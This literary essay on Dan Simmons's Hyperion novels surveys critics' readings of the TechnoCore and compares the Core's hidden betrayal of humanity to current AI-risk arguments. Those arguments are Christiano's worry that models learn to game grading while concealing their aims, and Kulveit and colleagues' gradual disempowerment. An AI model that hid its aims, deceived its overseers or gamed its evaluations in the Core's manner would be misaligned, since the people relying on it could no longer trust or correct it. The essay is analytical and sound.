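Auramo also reads the Core as a coloniser. Ummon's comparison with the settlers of North America directly supports this reading, and the Consul's tale sets the Hegemony's extermination of intelligent species beside the Core's part in the death of Old Earth. Auramo infers that the fear of AI in these books is an old fear in a new setting, since people are afraid that machines will do to them what people have already done to one another. This idea is better than the general warning and partly undermines it, because if humans also behave this way, the trouble can't lie only in the Core being artificial.

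Auramo contrasts the machines with an "organic" utopia. Kassad, the soldier among the pilgrims, visits a far future where people heal by touch and fly with their own wings (pages 670–671). Auramo describes this as a future without technology and sees the Ousters as its forerunners. But the Ousters have technology, including the fleet they use to invade Hyperion and the biosciences, which the Consul lists among their achievements.

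Otero i Besolí handles the Ousters more carefully, by asking two questions about every group in the books. The first is whether a change improves human beings and keeps them at the centre or produces something that replaces them. The second is whether it works through machinery or living tissue. Hegemony citizens have improved themselves with machinery, while Ousters have used biology, with machines mostly for war and transport. The Core is a mechanical successor to humanity, "a posthuman force of control and oppression". The dolphins of Maui-Covenant, which lived alongside the islanders until the Hegemony came, represent a biological world in which humans don't rule.

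On this reading, the main conflict is between machinery and biology. The Hegemony is human but sides with the Core for most of the story, and its opponents all prefer living things to devices. Otero i Besolí guesses that Simmons shares their preference. The cruciform complicates that guess, because it is a living parasite that the Core uses to enslave people. Androids also complicate it, because they are artificial beings who are victims. The Hegemony breeds them for colonial labour and keeps them in servitude.

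### The hidden workforce

*Galactic Empires and the Contemporary Extravaganza* (Palmer, 1999) compares Simmons with the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks and treats the far-future civilisations of both as exaggerated pictures of the rich countries of the late twentieth century. It reads the Hegemony as a response to "the decadent consumerism of the 1980s". Silenus's house caricatures people who move between Manhattan, Aspen and Cannes, and the planets resemble theme parks, each built around some piece of Earth's past. Citizens can buy, play and travel as they please, but they can't make a difference to anything.

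In this reading, the Core is an unseen workforce. Machines calculate and remember while people amuse themselves, until it emerges that the machines have been putting human brains to work. Palmer calls this a "return of repressed labor". The phrase gives the use of travellers' brains a meaning beyond the plot, because people who had arranged never to think about work were doing it without knowing.

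Palmer overstates how much leisure the Hegemony's citizens have. On the morning the portals close, parents have gone to work on other planets as usual, and Otero i Besolí describes citizens who hardly rest because they can look things up while they work. The two accounts are consistent if the work that has disappeared is in science and technology. Palmer says people live off these "as the rich live off their parents' money", and the Hegemony had certainly left the farcasters to the Core.

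A more serious problem is that Palmer writes that the portals broke down because the Core "turned on its human masters", leaving out Gladstone's order. The omission suits Palmer's argument that people in these novels enjoy and suffer but have no political choice, since Gladstone's order is about as large a political choice as anyone could make. Palmer could answer that Gladstone was one person among a hundred billion, and that the rest learned of her choice too late to affect it.

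### Convergence, and Simmons's own views

Some of the most sympathetic characters also do not fit a simple message against machines. The Core made both Keats cybrids. Johnny loves Lamia, and Severn spends his last days trying to help Gladstone. Aenea, the heroine of the later books, is the daughter of Lamia and Johnny, so the Core designed one of her parents.

*Evolving Humanity and Mystical Empathy*, a paper for the American Academy of Religion's meeting in November 2025, takes up this side of the story. According to its abstract, Simmons imagines people transcending their limits partly through "human and AI convergence". The abstract links this idea to Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed evolution was drawing minds together towards God. Father Duré, who saw the corpses in the labyrinth, takes the name Teilhard when he becomes pope at the end of the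 second book.

This reading covers all four novels and suits the last two best. In *The Fall of Hyperion*, the most extensive joining of human and machine minds happens inside the farcasters without the travellers' knowledge, and a Templar leader calls the union of humanity and the Core evil. A defender of convergence can reply that the evil lay in using the travellers' minds without their consent, whereas Aenea's followers individually choose to accept her communion.

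Simmons's remarks are closer to this view than to Auramo's. When BookPage asked in 1997 whether the books were a kind of prophecy, he said that he didn't believe in prophecy and called them "a story, a development of ideas". He was less interested in artificial intelligence than in artificial life, "a new, evolving life form arising within our datasphere" that enters into a living relationship with humanity. He connected this with Keats's theme of one race of gods giving way to another. In Keats's *Hyperion*, one of the defeated gods urges the others to accept their replacement because their successors surpass them in beauty, an attitude the Ultimates would share. Simmons kept this pattern, but in his story the older race resists.

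In an interview with Philip Purser-Hallard, Simmons recommended *Out of Control* by Kevin Kelly, then the executive editor of *Wired*, as the best discussion of "our relationship to our autonomous creations". Kelly argues that complex machines are becoming more like living things, and that their makers will have to give up some control over them. In Times Higher Education, Tony Durham called the book a "rambling 600-page brain-dump" on artificial life, robots, markets and self-organising systems. It appeared in 1994, too late to have shaped the first two Hyperion novels, but Simmons acknowledged it in the last one.

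Simmons made these remarks at least seven years after *The Fall of Hyperion*, and he may have thought differently when he wrote the novel. The remarks show more curiosity about machine life than fear of it. The line about a "soul-destroying tyranny" belongs to Gladstone, a politician at war, and nothing in the interviews suggests that Simmons would have said it himself.

### Readers in 2026

Simmons's death in February 2026 sent many people back to the books, and some of them paid little attention to AI. Defector's *Dan Simmons Is Dead, So It’s Time To Read ‘Hyperion’* recommends the first novel as an "imaginative, sympathetic portrait of people" and never mentions the Core. Lit Hub's *On the Road to Canterbury* treats storytelling as the novel's central idea, a way of preserving meaning when a war may end all human life. Both pieces concentrate on *Hyperion*, which ends before anyone learns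 where the Core is located, so they are weak evidence of how readers interpret AI in the sequel.

One blogger, rereading *Hyperion*, noticed how often people talk about artificial general intelligence as a single mind with a single attitude to humanity. Simmons's AIs are split into three factions with different priorities, and the blogger wondered whether real AI might also turn out to be less uniform than people fear. Critics who notice the division describe it differently. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction counts two factions, one believing that the universe needs disorder to thrive and the other that it needs order. This makes the quarrel sound more philosophical than it is for Ummon, because he expects the winning side's god to consume him.

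The blogger's point is good, but the plot offers only limited reassurance. The faction that betrays the others to Gladstone had helped keep their secret for centuries and spoke up only when its own survival was at risk. A divided group of AIs may include an ally, but humans still need a way to check what that ally tells them.

### Comparing the Core with present AI

In *Tietoisuuden virtausta kvasihavainnoituvissa Gibson-matriiseissa*, a Finnish master's thesis on the first novel, Ahonen (2022) finds that some programs in *Hyperion* resemble existing systems, but considers its conscious, personal AIs far from reality. They owe more to cyberpunk, where AIs inhabit their own virtual world, and to a strain of space opera in which they are nearly supernatural. The thesis opens with a Google engineer who had recently claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious and feared being switched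 off, which Ahonen takes as a sign of how readily people see human qualities in unfamiliar things.

That warning is sound, but dated in one respect. Ahonen finished in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and software that converses fluently and acts on its users' behalf has since become ordinary. Readers no longer need to imagine relying on an artificial adviser. Whether any such system is conscious remains unsettled, but Gladstone needs to know what her advisers will do, and they could ruin her whether or not they feel anything.

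Two current worries about AI resemble parts of Gladstone's problem, though neither comes from a discussion of Simmons. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned for years that AI systems could take control from people. Part of the concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models can learn to game the grading.

The Hegemony also judged its machines by whether the portals worked and the forecasts came true, but it could not see the machines' aims. A long record of success is then weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. If an honest adviser and a treacherous one would both have got the first thousand forecasts right, those forecasts don't help to tell them apart.

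The two cases differ in how the hidden aim arises. The Core has a project of its own and lies to protect it. In Christiano's version, nobody needs to have planned anything at the start, because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that only appears helpful. Unlike Gladstone, developers can also retrain a model, test it in staged situations and examine its internal workings, although all these methods are imperfect.

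The second worry is dependence. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI plotting against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want. People who have lost economic power then find it harder to defend their political power, though each step may have looked sensible to whoever took it.

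Much of life in the Web fits this account. Otero i Besolí points out that constant access to information has devalued knowledge, and that citizens have lost the habits of memorising, researching and reading. One pilgrim says that being cut off from the network is "like being blind and deaf". Silenus traces writing from the Word to the word processor, the "thought processor" and finally the death of literature. He is a poet with a grievance, but his complaint resembles Gladstone's about inertia. The suffering after the portals closed also came from dependence, since losing a trustworthy network would have been just as hard.

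In the novel, an autopsy exposes the enemy and Gladstone wakes up knowing where to strike, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a process with no such moment of discovery. They also worry about what happens when people are no longer needed, whereas the Core still needs human brains. The Core would have kept a few million people alive for that purpose but confined them to the tunnels for good, so being useful to a more powerful party is not much protection by itself.

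Other parts of the story have no counterpart in present AI. Gladstone believes that the Core has one hidden home, which a fleet can destroy in a single operation. Real AI systems run in data centres in many countries, under competing owners, and anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy of a publicly released model. A government could shut down a particular company's machines, but destroying any 263 targets would not remove AI from the world. Most of the data centres' locations are also public, so finding them is easier than understanding what the systems inside them are doing.

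Computing with travellers' brains is a plot device, since a civilisation able to build farcasters would presumably have better processors. The nearest real practice is training models, often without the writers' knowledge, on text they wrote for other purposes. That resembles Palmer's hidden labour, but it uses the products of people's thinking rather than their brains.

### Whether a novel can be evidence

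A sceptic can object that a story in which AIs betray humanity tells us nothing about how often real ones would. Simmons decided that the Core was guilty, and he could as easily have made it innocent and Gladstone a paranoid who destroyed civilisation because of a dream. The story's detail also makes it more vivid but less likely. Suppose the plot depends on five things: the machines secede, they hide in the transport system, they compute with brains, one faction defects, and a single strike can stop the attack. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five would be about 3 per cent.

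This objection is correct about prediction, and Simmons, who disclaimed prophecy, would probably have accepted it. The best reply is that a story can serve as a thought experiment by setting out a situation in enough detail for readers to ask which conclusions follow from which facts. A reader who assumed that centuries of good service prove good intentions can see from the Core that they don't. This holds even if no such machine ever exists, because the point is about what the evidence can establish. Simmons made a compatible point to Steven H Silver in 2003, when he compared science fiction to poetry and said that it works deep in metaphor and needs more collaboration from the reader.

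The reply has a limit, since a novelist can make an impossible thing seem to work. Readers have to check each step against something outside the book, and the point about track records passes that check, but the TechnoCore's use of human brains for computing does not. The plot can also skew what readers look for. A thriller needs a culprit and a decisive act, so someone who learned about AI mainly from Gladstone's war might look for a conspiracy and an off switch and overlook the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.
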